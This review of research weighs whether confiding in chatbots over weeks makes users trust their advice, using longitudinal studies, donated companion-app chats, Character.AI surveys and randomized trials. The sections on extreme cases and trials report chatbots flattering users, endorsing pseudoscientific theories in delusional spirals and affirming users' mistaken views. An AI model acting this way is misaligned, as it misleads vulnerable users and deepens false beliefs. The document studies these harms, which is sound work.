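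The topic probably matters too. Pepper asked about something personal every time, while people who chatted with Mitsuku had to find their own topics. Laban and colleagues randomized the order of Pepper's topics, so the answers did not grow longer simply because more personal questions came later. Session length explains less. Mitsuku's chats and Pepper's interviews were both short but had different results, and half-hour sessions did not prevent the decline among students who used the chatbot.

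*Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a thesis based on 11 case studies of people using a GPT-4 chatbot, points out that laboratory studies of groups contradict studies of individuals in everyday life, and argues that averages describe friendship poorly. If so, the falling averages and the interviews with attached users could both be correct, but about different people.

### Newer chatbots in everyday use

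These older systems differ considerably from current ones. Mitsuku relied on scripts and could seldom refer to an earlier chat, whereas a current assistant writes each reply for the user and may draw on months of stored conversation, so the complaint that the chatbot forgets everything is less likely to apply today. Later studies used systems closer to today's, although even the newest, GPT-4.1, is no longer current.

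Landerberg, Flatmo and Said studied trust directly in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026). In 2024 they asked 27 Swedish and Norwegian adults under 31 to use My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, however they liked for four weeks. Participants answered open-ended questions in three surveys, and 25 completed all three. Their trust diverged over the month. Some found the chatbot more natural to talk to and discovered new uses for it, while others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, advertising or a lack of transparency. No participants described a strong bond with the chatbot.

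Many participants followed My AI's suggestions when little was at stake but would not rely on it for scientific or complicated facts. One reported, "I could make a banger carbonara from what it told me", and he could check that advice by tasting the result. Another would use it only for inspiration because he couldn't verify what it said. Trusting it for some tasks and not others (functional specificity) looks sensible, but the researchers did not test My AI's answers, and it may have been better at science than these users assumed.

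People who thought of My AI as a social chatbot tolerated imprecision more than those who treated it as a search tool, and rated its performance more highly. This could lead to overtrust if someone who forgives a vague answer about a film also forgives one about a medicine. But these users may have asked it for things where precision didn't matter. Participants also chose how to see the chatbot, so those who saw it as social may already have been more forgiving by nature.

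Trust to confide was also low. Nearly all participants were unsure what Snapchat did with their data, so many limited what they shared. There was little intimate disclosure, so *Trust as a Situated User State* is weak evidence about what happens after weeks of it. The researchers also recruited through their own networks, which may have brought in people with similar attitudes to technology.

### When researchers ask people to confide

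Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, ran a five-week study in the summer of 2024 that 149 people finished. At the researchers' request, 89 of them used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to discuss personal matters such as relationships, money worries or physical symptoms. The other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The researchers balanced the groups on gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions, and surveyed everyone weekly.

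Attachment rose by 61% among the people who confided and by 28% in the comparison group. The difference of 33 percentage points is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 64. Perceived empathy also rose by 26 points more among those who confided. One participant said they felt attached because of ChatGPT "knowing so much about me that others, even my close friends, do not". Still, only 36 of the 89 agreed at the end that they felt attached.

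Percentages like these can mislead on a five-point scale, where moving from 1 to 2 is a 100% rise and moving from 4 to 5 is only a 25% rise. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, because the active users rated their assigned chatbot while the others rated AI in general. In a separate analysis, the gap between the groups did not widen significantly over time, so the study does not show that each further week of confiding adds closeness.

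Reliance did not clearly follow attachment. The change in reported dependence was almost the same in both groups (a difference of −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −12 to 10). At the end, active users agreed slightly more that they relied on AI for decisions and advice on important parts of their lives, averaging 2.74 out of 5 against about 2.35, but this difference was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with closeness growing without affecting trust in advice, or with a modest effect that 149 people were too few to detect.

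The written answers contain a hint of the suspected route. Among 18 people whose attachment had increased and who said they had become emotionally attached, six described the chatbot as a friend they could trust both for advice and with their feelings, as the woman with the back injury might. But Chandra and colleagues did not check the advice those six people received, so their trust may have been deserved. The weekly surveys did not measure trust separately either, because the perceived empathy scale combined it with a sense of being understood.

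The comparison group makes this study better evidence of cause than most of the others. However, any effect would come from the combination of daily use, emotional topics and paid subscriptions, not from disclosure alone. The researchers could read the conversations and repeatedly told participants so, which may have kept some people from confiding what they would tell their own assistant.

### What users bring with them, and what they think it remembers

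People may carry their feelings about one chatbot over to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited people who already used Replika or Character.AI and had them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain GPT-4.1 chatbot that could draw on their earlier sessions. Participants' views of their own companion predicted their views of the new chatbot. Their views of the two chatbots differed at first but began to converge in the third week.

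This is a little worrying for calibration, because if someone's opinion of a new chatbot drifts towards their opinion of an old one, the change may reflect habit more than anything the new one has done. But the questionnaires covered topics such as closeness, disclosure and apparent intelligence, not whether participants believed particular answers.

Dropout could also produce some of the convergence, since the study had 110 participants in the first week and 84 in the last. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 26 who left had rated the two chatbots two points apart, the 84 who stayed had rated them one point apart, and nobody changed their ratings. The average gap would still shrink from (26 × 2 + 84 × 1) / 110, or about 1.24 points, to 1.

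Hwang and colleagues also surveyed 303 companion users to test whether a parasocial bond comes before engagement and disclosure. When they reversed the order in their statistical models, about half of the significant paths stopped being significant, which they take as partial support for the original order. But a survey taken at one moment can't establish which came first.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk to a voice agent running on GPT-4o-mini in ten daily sessions of about five minutes each. The agent stored earlier conversations and opened each new one with a reference to the last. When students rated its memory highly after one session, they tended to feel more comfortable confiding in it during the next. A pleasant conversation made that day's session more enjoyable but had no similar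 effect on the next one.

The students who had felt more familiar with the agent, or more comfortable confiding in it, later rated its memory higher. One of the two questions used to calculate the memory score asked whether the agent understood them, so the score partly measured perceived understanding. A user could therefore come to think that an assistant remembers and understands their situation well because they like it.

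Sumida and colleagues also stress sudden changes between sessions. They call a change a crash if it was more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a surge if it was more than one above. Comfort with confiding crashed in 9% of transitions between sessions and surged in 16%. If changes were normally distributed, about 16% would fall beyond each limit, so these counts alone don't show that the relationships were unusually abrupt. They do show that a student's ratings could shift a good deal from one day to the next, which a weekly survey could easily miss.

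### From company to practical use

*A tool or a social being?* (2024), a study of voice assistants, comes closest to linking disclosure with later practical use. It reports surveying 354 users twice over two months. It distinguishes relational use, where people treat the assistant as a social being, from functional use, where they treat it as a tool. People who made more relational use of the assistant at first later made more functional use of it. Relational use also led to more relational use, through self-disclosure. Functional use reduced relational use, apparently because people who use an assistant as a tool disclose little to it.

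This is some evidence against the idea that people first find an assistant useful and then begin to confide in it. It fits better with the idea that a social relationship leads people to ask for more practical help. But people can use an assistant more without believing it more, since a task like setting a timer requires very little trust. With only two surveys, it is also hard to separate change within a person from lasting differences between people. For example, lonely people with a lot of free time might score highly on everything.

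The same users became more worried about privacy after disclosing more, but their worries did not reduce what they disclosed later. Participants in the My AI study, by contrast, said that privacy worries made them share less. They may have been describing what they thought they ought to do, or Snapchat's advertising may have worried them more than a voice assistant worried the other users. Either way, continued disclosure is poor evidence that someone feels safe.

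### People who stop

Users who lose trust in a chatbot are likely to stop using it, and researchers then tend to stop collecting data on them. Several participants in the My AI study said they would not keep using the chatbot because of concerns about trust. About a quarter of the participants in the study by Chandra and colleagues dropped out. Some may only have been busy, but others may have caught the chatbot giving bad advice and reasonably left. If so, the people who remained would look more trusting on average than the group that started.

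Paying participants to finish a study can reduce dropout, but it also makes their answers less representative of ordinary use. Laban and colleagues lost only one of 40 participants, perhaps partly because they paid a £20 bonus for completing all ten sessions. The bonus may have kept in people who would otherwise have given up on Pepper after a week at home. Studies of people who chose their chatbot are closer to ordinary use but miss those who quit. One project combined diaries, interviews and chat transcripts from 24 frequent users of generative AI for emotional support, which makes it possible to compare what users felt with what the chatbot wrote, but only for people who kept using it.

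This selection gets stronger over time. The longest of these studies lasted 12 weeks, while a panel of Character.AI users ran for a year, and someone still confiding in a chatbot after a year has had many chances to leave. If long-term users trust its advice more than new users do, their trust may have grown, or the people who trusted it less may have left.

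## Records of real companion use

Researchers chose the chatbot in most of the studies that followed users over weeks. People who chose their own companion app have left other evidence in donated chat histories, large surveys and a few court records. This evidence shows what they confide and how they ask for advice, but it doesn't show whether the advice was right, except in some extreme cases.

### Donated conversations

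*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding transcripts that contained only fictional role-play. The donors came from Hwang and colleagues' survey of 303 companion users. Three to five coders read each conversation message by message, looking for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of "relational harm", meaning bad outcomes, such as distress or dependency, that arose from the user's dealings with the chatbot.

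Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The most frequent behaviour was telling the chatbot about one's private life, so a user who once mentioned that her parents had been fighting would count towards the 63.2%. They stress that no single behaviour establishes a problem. They also count confiding as a possible sign of overreliance, so their data can't show whether one leads to the other.

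They call reliance "overreliance" when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They note that research on AI-assisted decisions uses the word to mean accepting wrong advice, but argue that emotional support has no equivalent of a wrong answer. By their definition, a man who compulsively consults a chatbot that always advises him well is overreliant. The woman with the back injury would not be overreliant if she calmly signed a bad settlement because her assistant recommended it.

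The category closest to trust in advice is the one they call parasocial trust, which means treating the chatbot's advice or judgement as a credible guide in personal matters. It includes asking for guidance as well as accepting or acting on it. If the injured woman donated her chats, her question about whether to sign would probably count, even if she also planned to ring a lawyer.

The table gives the five most common behaviours and how often each occurred together with a harm.

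| Behaviour | Messages | Conversations | Co-occurrences with harm | Co-occurrences per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | 26 | 4 |
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 27 | 6 |
| Parasocial trust | 201 | 22 | 21 | 10 |
| Depending on it emotionally | 178 | 16 | 25 | 14 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgements | 87 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

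Confiding has the lowest rate in the last column, and deferring to the chatbot has the highest. Perhaps how people use a chatbot's opinion matters more than how much they tell it. I would not rely on these rates, though, because all the harms came from 12 people. The five rows add up to 119 co-occurrences, but the coders found only 117 instances of harm, so they must have counted some harms under more than one behaviour.

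The definitions of parasocial trust and dependency also overlap. In 11 of the 21 cases involving parasocial trust, the harm was dependency, which the coders defined partly as relying on the chatbot for guidance or decisions. Someone who keeps asking for advice could therefore be counted as showing both the behaviour and the harm.

Some of the trust in these conversations looks reasonable. One woman followed her chatbot's advice to talk to other people about her problems and said it had helped. Another user objected when her chatbot kept blaming her relationship troubles on her own emotional patterns. She still asked for its advice, but told it that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and things went badly. She confided a great deal and relied on its guidance without believing everything it told her. The transcript doesn't show whether the guidance was good.

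Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well language models could detect these behaviours. For parasocial trust, the best set-up had an F1 score of 0.912 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are real cases with the share of real cases that the model flags. One in five messages in the test was a real case, but in the full set of conversations only 201 of 12,726 user messages (1.6%) showed parasocial trust.

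That difference matters a lot for anyone hoping to monitor real chats. Suppose the model found 91.2% of the real cases in the test, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. It would have wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the other messages. At these rates, it would produce about 183 correct flags and 276 false ones across the full set, so most of its flags would be wrong. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the test. Even a perfect detector would only find people seeking or accepting guidance. It wouldn't show whether the guidance deserved their trust.

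The conversations don't show much about change over weeks either. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered 0.1 days, or between two and three hours. The average was 92 days because a few histories were very long.

### Surveys of Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss many who have come to treat it as a companion.

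The survey measured self-disclosure with seven statements, such as "I feel less shy when communicating with a character chatbot". These are about how comfortable people feel, so they are closer to measuring whether people trust the chatbot enough to confide in it than how much they disclose. Someone who has told the chatbot very little could still agree with all seven.

The donated chats are better evidence of what people disclosed. The researchers used a language model to sort messages by how much they revealed. Among high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Low-disclosure conversations were more often about topics like philosophy or work stress.

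Greater willingness to disclose went with slightly higher well-being among people who mainly used chatbots for purposes other than companionship (a coefficient of 0.08), but with lower well-being among those who mainly wanted companionship (0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30). Stanford University (2026) points out in its account of the study that disclosure in human relationships usually goes with higher well-being. But the companionship group contained only about 130 people, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant when the researchers identified companionship from participants' own descriptions of their chatbot.

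The survey was taken at one point in time, so it also can't show that confiding in a companion makes people feel worse. Unhappy people may have more to confide and fewer people to tell. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is stronger than this evidence can support.

A few participants mentioned trust in advice unprompted when describing how chatbots had affected them, although the survey did not measure it. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, one says of the information they looked up, "It gives almost 90% accuracy rate". Nobody knows what the participant had asked or how many answers were correct.

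Some of the same researchers later ran a panel study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About 700 of the 743 missing people had stopped using the recruitment site, so the researchers could not contact them. This makes the 63% attrition less worrying than a loss that size usually is. The follow-up also included 108 people who had given up the chatbots, so it relies less on satisfied users than most long studies do.

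People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more willing to disclose a year later (standardized coefficient 0.28). Those who were more willing to disclose at the start did not go on to use chatbots significantly more intensively (−0.03) or more for companionship (0.08), and they were no more likely to keep using them. The researchers gave the 108 people who quit a disclosure score of zero, which could have produced the first result because light users were more likely to quit. However, the researchers report consistent results without those people.

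This is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot draws people into a deeper relationship with it, but it is weaker evidence about the first few weeks of use. Everyone in the panel had already used Character.AI for more than a month, and about half for over a year, so they may have settled into their habits before the first survey.

Average willingness to disclose didn't rise over the year. On a seven-point scale, the mean of the three questions was 5.07 in the first survey and 4.92 among those still using chatbots in the second. The two averages come from partly different people, so the small drop may not mean that anyone became less willing to disclose.

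The panel did not measure trust in advice either. The closest evidence is how people described their chatbot. Among those who kept using one, the share who described it as an adviser for reflection and support barely changed, from 7.6% to 7.3%. These descriptions don't measure how far people believed their chatbot, and those who called it a friend may have followed its advice just as readily.

In the follow-up, people who were more willing to disclose to chatbots spent less time with other people in person (−0.15). This could affect calibration, because friends and relatives can point out when a chatbot has given bad advice. A participant in the earlier survey reported no longer talking to their husband, and knowing that they could get a "solution to each problem just by typing it". That person may have had fewer chances to hear a second opinion. The panel did not test this explanation, and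 because it measured disclosure and time with other people in the same survey, it can't show which came first.

### Who donates their chats

People who share their conversations with researchers are unlikely to be typical users. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, 237 of the 1,131 participants (21%) donated chats. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports that people with higher disclosure scores were more likely to donate, with a logistic regression coefficient of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.57). Each one-unit increase in the score multiplied the odds of donating by about 1.46, which would raise a 21% chance to about 28%. Donors also tended to have lower well-being and, according to the same regression, to use chatbots less intensively.

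Someone who is comfortable telling a chatbot about their life may also be more comfortable showing the conversation to a researcher, so donated chats probably make users look more confiding than they are.

If users who confide a lot are more likely to donate their chats, the effect on an estimate of overtrust might be small. In a hypothetical example, half of all users confide a lot, and 30% of them overtrust their chatbot, compared with 10% of the rest, so the true rate is 20%. If 28% of the confiding users and 21% of the others donate their chats, the overtrust rate among donors is about 21%. The bias would be larger if overtrust itself affected whether people donated.

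Participants' choice of which conversations to donate could matter more. They could also remove sensitive passages. Someone who had followed terrible advice might leave out that conversation from embarrassment, or include it so that researchers would see it. The researchers corrected statistically for donation bias, but their equation for predicting who would donate included only age, gender, relationship status and length of use. Because the equation left out disclosure, the correction could account only indirectly for the bias towards people who confide, through assumptions about unmeasured differences between donors and others. This kind of correction also can't recover conversations that donors left out.

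### Extreme cases

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit filed in 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, she alleges that he withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. If the allegations are true, a user can become dangerously attached to a companion, but the case doesn't establish how often this happens. Attachment is also different from believing a chatbot's advice.

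Extreme beliefs are easier to connect with overtrust. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light.

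These logs are unusual because an outsider can often tell that the chatbot was wrong. When a chatbot endorses a bogus theory of faster-than-light travel and the user believes it, we can tell that the user trusted it too much without knowing what happened next. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. One told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions of dollars.

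Moore and colleagues recruited people because they had been harmed, and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common delusions are, even though all 19 users had them. Every user also expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. There was no comparison group of people who felt equally close to a chatbot and stayed sceptical, so we can't tell whether closeness made these users believe the chatbot. Some may have held unusual beliefs first and grown fond of the chatbot because it agreed with them.

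Most of these conversations took place with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots with transcripts from 18 people who reported such spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours associated with the spirals.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers. Users did not have to volunteer their chats, so the study avoids the self-selection that affects donated chats. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Rates of this and similar risks were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

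A rate per conversation can be misleading for someone who talks to an assistant every day. If each conversation carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, a person who had 100 conversations would have about a 10% chance of at least one such exchange (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The risk is probably concentrated among a few users, so most people's chance would be much lower and some people's much higher. The researchers measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe.

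In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages the assistant had drafted, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and a rating given right after the conversation would not have reflected that regret.

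## Randomized trials of repeated conversation

Users of companion apps decide how much to confide, so their chats and survey answers can't show whether confiding made them trust the chatbot's advice. A trial that randomly assigns people to different topics or chatbots gives better evidence, because the groups should otherwise be alike. Researchers have run several such trials over days or weeks, some with more than a thousand people. In one, people who talked about personal matters relied on a chatbot more than people who talked about politics, and the difference grew over a month. But nobody has assigned people to confide more while keeping everything else the same, or checked whether the advice people got about their own lives was right.

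### What the researchers varied

The largest trial comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They enrolled 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. Half were randomly assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the rest to debate UK policy. Separately, half had a chatbot that used summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh each day.

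Kirk and colleagues also varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed simulated feelings, disclosed things about themselves and showed interest in the user. The relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal. The researchers created both by training a steering vector, a pattern that shifts a model's manner when added to its internal activity, and applying it to an open model, Llama 3.1. They used five strengths, from −1 (most avoiding) through 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (most seeking). When test users asked the chatbot to behave more like a close friend, or more like a tool, their requests could override written instructions but barely changed a steered model's behavior.

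In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) varied the information a chatbot had about its user. They analysed data from 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next, and a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations. The third group's chatbot had a description of the user from the start, based on a long questionnaire about topics such as personality, politics and recent life events.

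In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how a chatbot responded to users' opinions. The longest of their five studies lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants in the United States. Some talked 12 times to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, and others to a neutral version or one that challenged them. A control group had no assigned chatbot. None of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

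### Closeness did not always grow

The trials had mixed results on whether people feel closer to a chatbot over time. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood over three weeks by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness rose by 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last.

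Novelty could explain a rise over five days but not one that continues for three weeks. The difference in models might matter, since Llama 3.1 is a weaker conversationalist than GPT-4o. The questions might also matter, because Kirk and colleagues' score included feeling connected to the chatbot, which could fade even if the user still thought the chatbot understood the problem. Topics are a less likely explanation, because the decline in the month-long trial also occurred among people who did not debate policy.

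Attachment can also grow while enjoyment fades. In the first session, people found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at finishing the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot, so it may reflect the ending more than steadily deepening attachment.

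Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, but 44% chose to say goodbye even though it took extra time. These people had reported more sadness at finishing their conversations (65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left).

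Some of them may only have been polite. To allow for this, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. But the researchers did not assign people at random between the two trials, so other differences could have contributed. The test is good evidence of attachment but not of trust in advice, since a person might say a fond goodbye to a chatbot whose suggestions they had ignored all month.

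*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group reported wanting company and support more than the word-game group on days 7 and 14 (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7), but the difference was gone by day 21.

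With 155 people, Guingrich and Graziano's trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. The differences in the bigger trials were often less than half that size, so Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed similar effects.

Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52). But people who attributed more mental states to the word games also reported larger social effects (0.33). Some of the correlation among Replika users may therefore come from a tendency to give high ratings to everything. The same tendency could make closeness and trust in advice look related in a survey when neither affects the other.

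### From feeling understood to relying on the chatbot

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbot versions that differed in how understood they made people feel, which tests fairly directly whether closeness leads people to trust advice. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised perceived understanding by 10.3 points out of 100 but reliance by only 2.7. They made almost no difference to how helpful people found the conversations (0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3).

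If feeling understood accounted for the entire effect on reliance, a ten-point increase in feeling understood would have raised reliance by fewer than three points. Reliance seems to have grown much less than closeness did, much as the hypothetical chain of weakening effects would predict. Even a small effect could matter if the advice was worse, and the relationship-seeking versions were considerably more sycophantic in separate tests.

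"Reliance" here also covers more than following advice, because it averages two answers, one about wishing between sessions to talk to the chatbot about problems or decisions, and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other (a correlation of 0.69), but a lonely user might want to talk to the chatbot without believing much of what it told them. Self-disclosure was measured with a single question about feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts, which shows whether people trusted the chatbot enough to confide in it, not how much they revealed.

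Emotional topics had a much larger effect than the chatbot's manner. Over the month, people assigned to these topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people assigned to politics. That gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing grew from 4.2 to 9.3.

Helpfulness ratings moved the other way. Averaged over the month, people rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, and the gap widened by 0.28 points a session. If it widened steadily, it grew from about 2 points at the start to about 7 by the end.

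Compared with people who debated policy, those who discussed their own lives became more comfortable confiding, wanted or used the chatbot's help more, and found each conversation less useful. Their reliance on the chatbot seems to have grown faster than its value to them. If the same thing happened to the injured woman, she might consult her assistant more and more about her marriage and debts while getting less out of it.

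But the comparison with politics makes this interpretation look stronger than it is. Someone who debates tax policy for ten minutes gets little advice to act on, whereas someone who discusses a quarrel with a sister can call her that evening. The two groups would therefore differ in reliance even if they trusted the chatbot equally. The gap could also widen without anyone's trust changing. A plan to change jobs takes time to carry out, so people discussing their careers may have had more advice to act on in the fourth week than in the first.

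A growing gap also doesn't show which group changed. Reliance might have risen among people discussing emotional topics or fallen among people tired of debating policy.

Helpfulness is also a poor substitute for accuracy. A chatbot can be right about a failing marriage and still leave the user feeling that the conversation didn't help. If users thought the advice was getting less helpful, they may have trusted it less even as they relied on it more, which can be reasonable for someone who has nobody else to ask. The trial includes no accuracy score to compare with either their reliance or their opinion.

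The same trial also collected data that could reveal more about influence. Every week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot and, in another task, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are keeping the results for a separate paper. If participants who had confided in the chatbot for four weeks were easier to persuade than they had been in the first week, that would be better evidence of growing influence than a questionnaire. It would be evidence of overtrust only if the chatbot had argued for something wrong.

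### Memory made less difference than expected

A memory could help a chatbot gain someone's trust, because the user no longer has to explain everything again. In the month-long trial, memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, although they noticed the memory. They rated how well the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations at 83.6 out of 100 when it had a memory and 33.0 when it had none. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points out of 100.

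People also perceived some personal attention that wasn't there. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, perceived memory or tailoring was 13 points higher with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one. This fits the earlier finding that students who felt familiar with a voice agent later rated its memory more highly.

Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that neither memory nor the questionnaire description changed closeness or how intimate people thought their conversations were. But when they used a language model to count disclosures in the transcripts, the count rose by about 0.25 a session in the memory group, compared with 0.16 in the group whose chatbot knew nothing. People may have been telling the chatbot more without noticing.

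That result was exploratory, and the count is a rough measure of confiding because it includes opinions and ordinary facts as well as feelings and personal experiences. "That film is terrible" would add as much as "my brother hasn't spoken to me since the funeral". Opinions and personal experiences accounted for the extra disclosures. A chatbot that brings up yesterday's conversation also gives people more to comment on, which could raise the count without making them more willing to reveal something painful.

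Knowing more about the user also didn't make the chatbot's advice easier to accept. After the first session, people with either kind of personalized chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than the control group, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the questionnaire, on a seven-point scale. Based on the fitted trends, both groups were still 0.2 to 0.3 points below the control group on the last day. Memory can't explain the initial difference in the memory group, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions on personalizing its replies may have changed how the chatbot behaved.

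These trials don't rule out a larger effect from a memory like that of the injured woman's assistant. The assistant's users supply details because they want help with their own problems, and after several months its memory may contain details that nobody else knows. The trials tested a much weaker version of this, with only a few summaries of short conversations on assigned topics.

### Ratings that rose in every group

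Participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues came to think better of the chatbot, whatever information it had about them. Their willingness to act on its advice rose by 0.08 points a session on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a point over the five days. They also found it more useful and competent, and described their conversations as deeper.

The control group's ratings also rose, even though its chatbot started each day with no information about the user, so better information can't explain the rise. If the chatbot's advice was no better on the fifth day than on the first, people grew more confident in it without good reason. But they may have learned to ask better questions, which would have made the chatbot more useful to them by the end.

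The topics are another possible explanation. On the first day, people described what they valued in a relationship. On the third, they discussed someone who drained their energy, and on the fifth, they planned a difficult conversation. The later topics were more intimate, and planning a conversation produces advice a person can act on at once. If everyone followed this order, we can't separate the effect of five days with a chatbot from the effect of five different topics. Randomizing the order, as Laban and colleagues did, would have avoided this problem.

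At least people were not simply giving higher marks to everything. Their ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed flat all week.

### Impossible uses for a paperclip

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether participants would copy bad suggestions from an AI assistant. After the fifth conversation, participants had to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip, and could open a box of 20 suggestions from the assistant. Ten were sensible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal or slicing loaves of bread. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions each participant copied.

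This is the only task in these trials with something close to right and wrong answers, and memory made no significant difference to the results. On average, people in the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more. The questionnaire group accepted 0.17 more, with the same standard error. If personalizing the chatbot did make people less critical on this task, the average effect was probably no more than about half a suggestion.

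The memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the sensible suggestions (p = 0.027) but not significantly more of the bad ones. A well-calibrated user would do the same, though Akbulut and colleagues describe these people as possibly more susceptible to the AI's suggestions. The result was exploratory and may be due to chance.

The answer key is doubtful because it listed two workable uses of a paperclip as impossible. A magnetized paperclip can replace a compass needle, and people do pick locks with bent ones. Someone who knew this would have scored as more over-reliant than someone who didn't.

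The payment scheme also makes the score harder to interpret. Participants expected 10 cents for each valid use and an extra $2 if every use on their list was valid. Someone whose list was perfect so far should have added a doubtful suggestion only if they were at least 95% sure of it, because they would lose $2 if it was wrong and earn only 10 cents if it was right. But someone who thought they had already made a mistake had no bonus left to lose, so they could have copied every remaining suggestion without risk. Two people with the same trust in the assistant could therefore have accepted very different numbers of bad ideas.

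Even with a perfect answer key, the task would be a weak test of whether trust builds up over time. Participants did it once, at the end, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted fewer impossible suggestions on the first day. Every group had also talked to a chatbot for five days, so if those conversations had made all of them equally gullible, the comparison between groups would have shown no difference.

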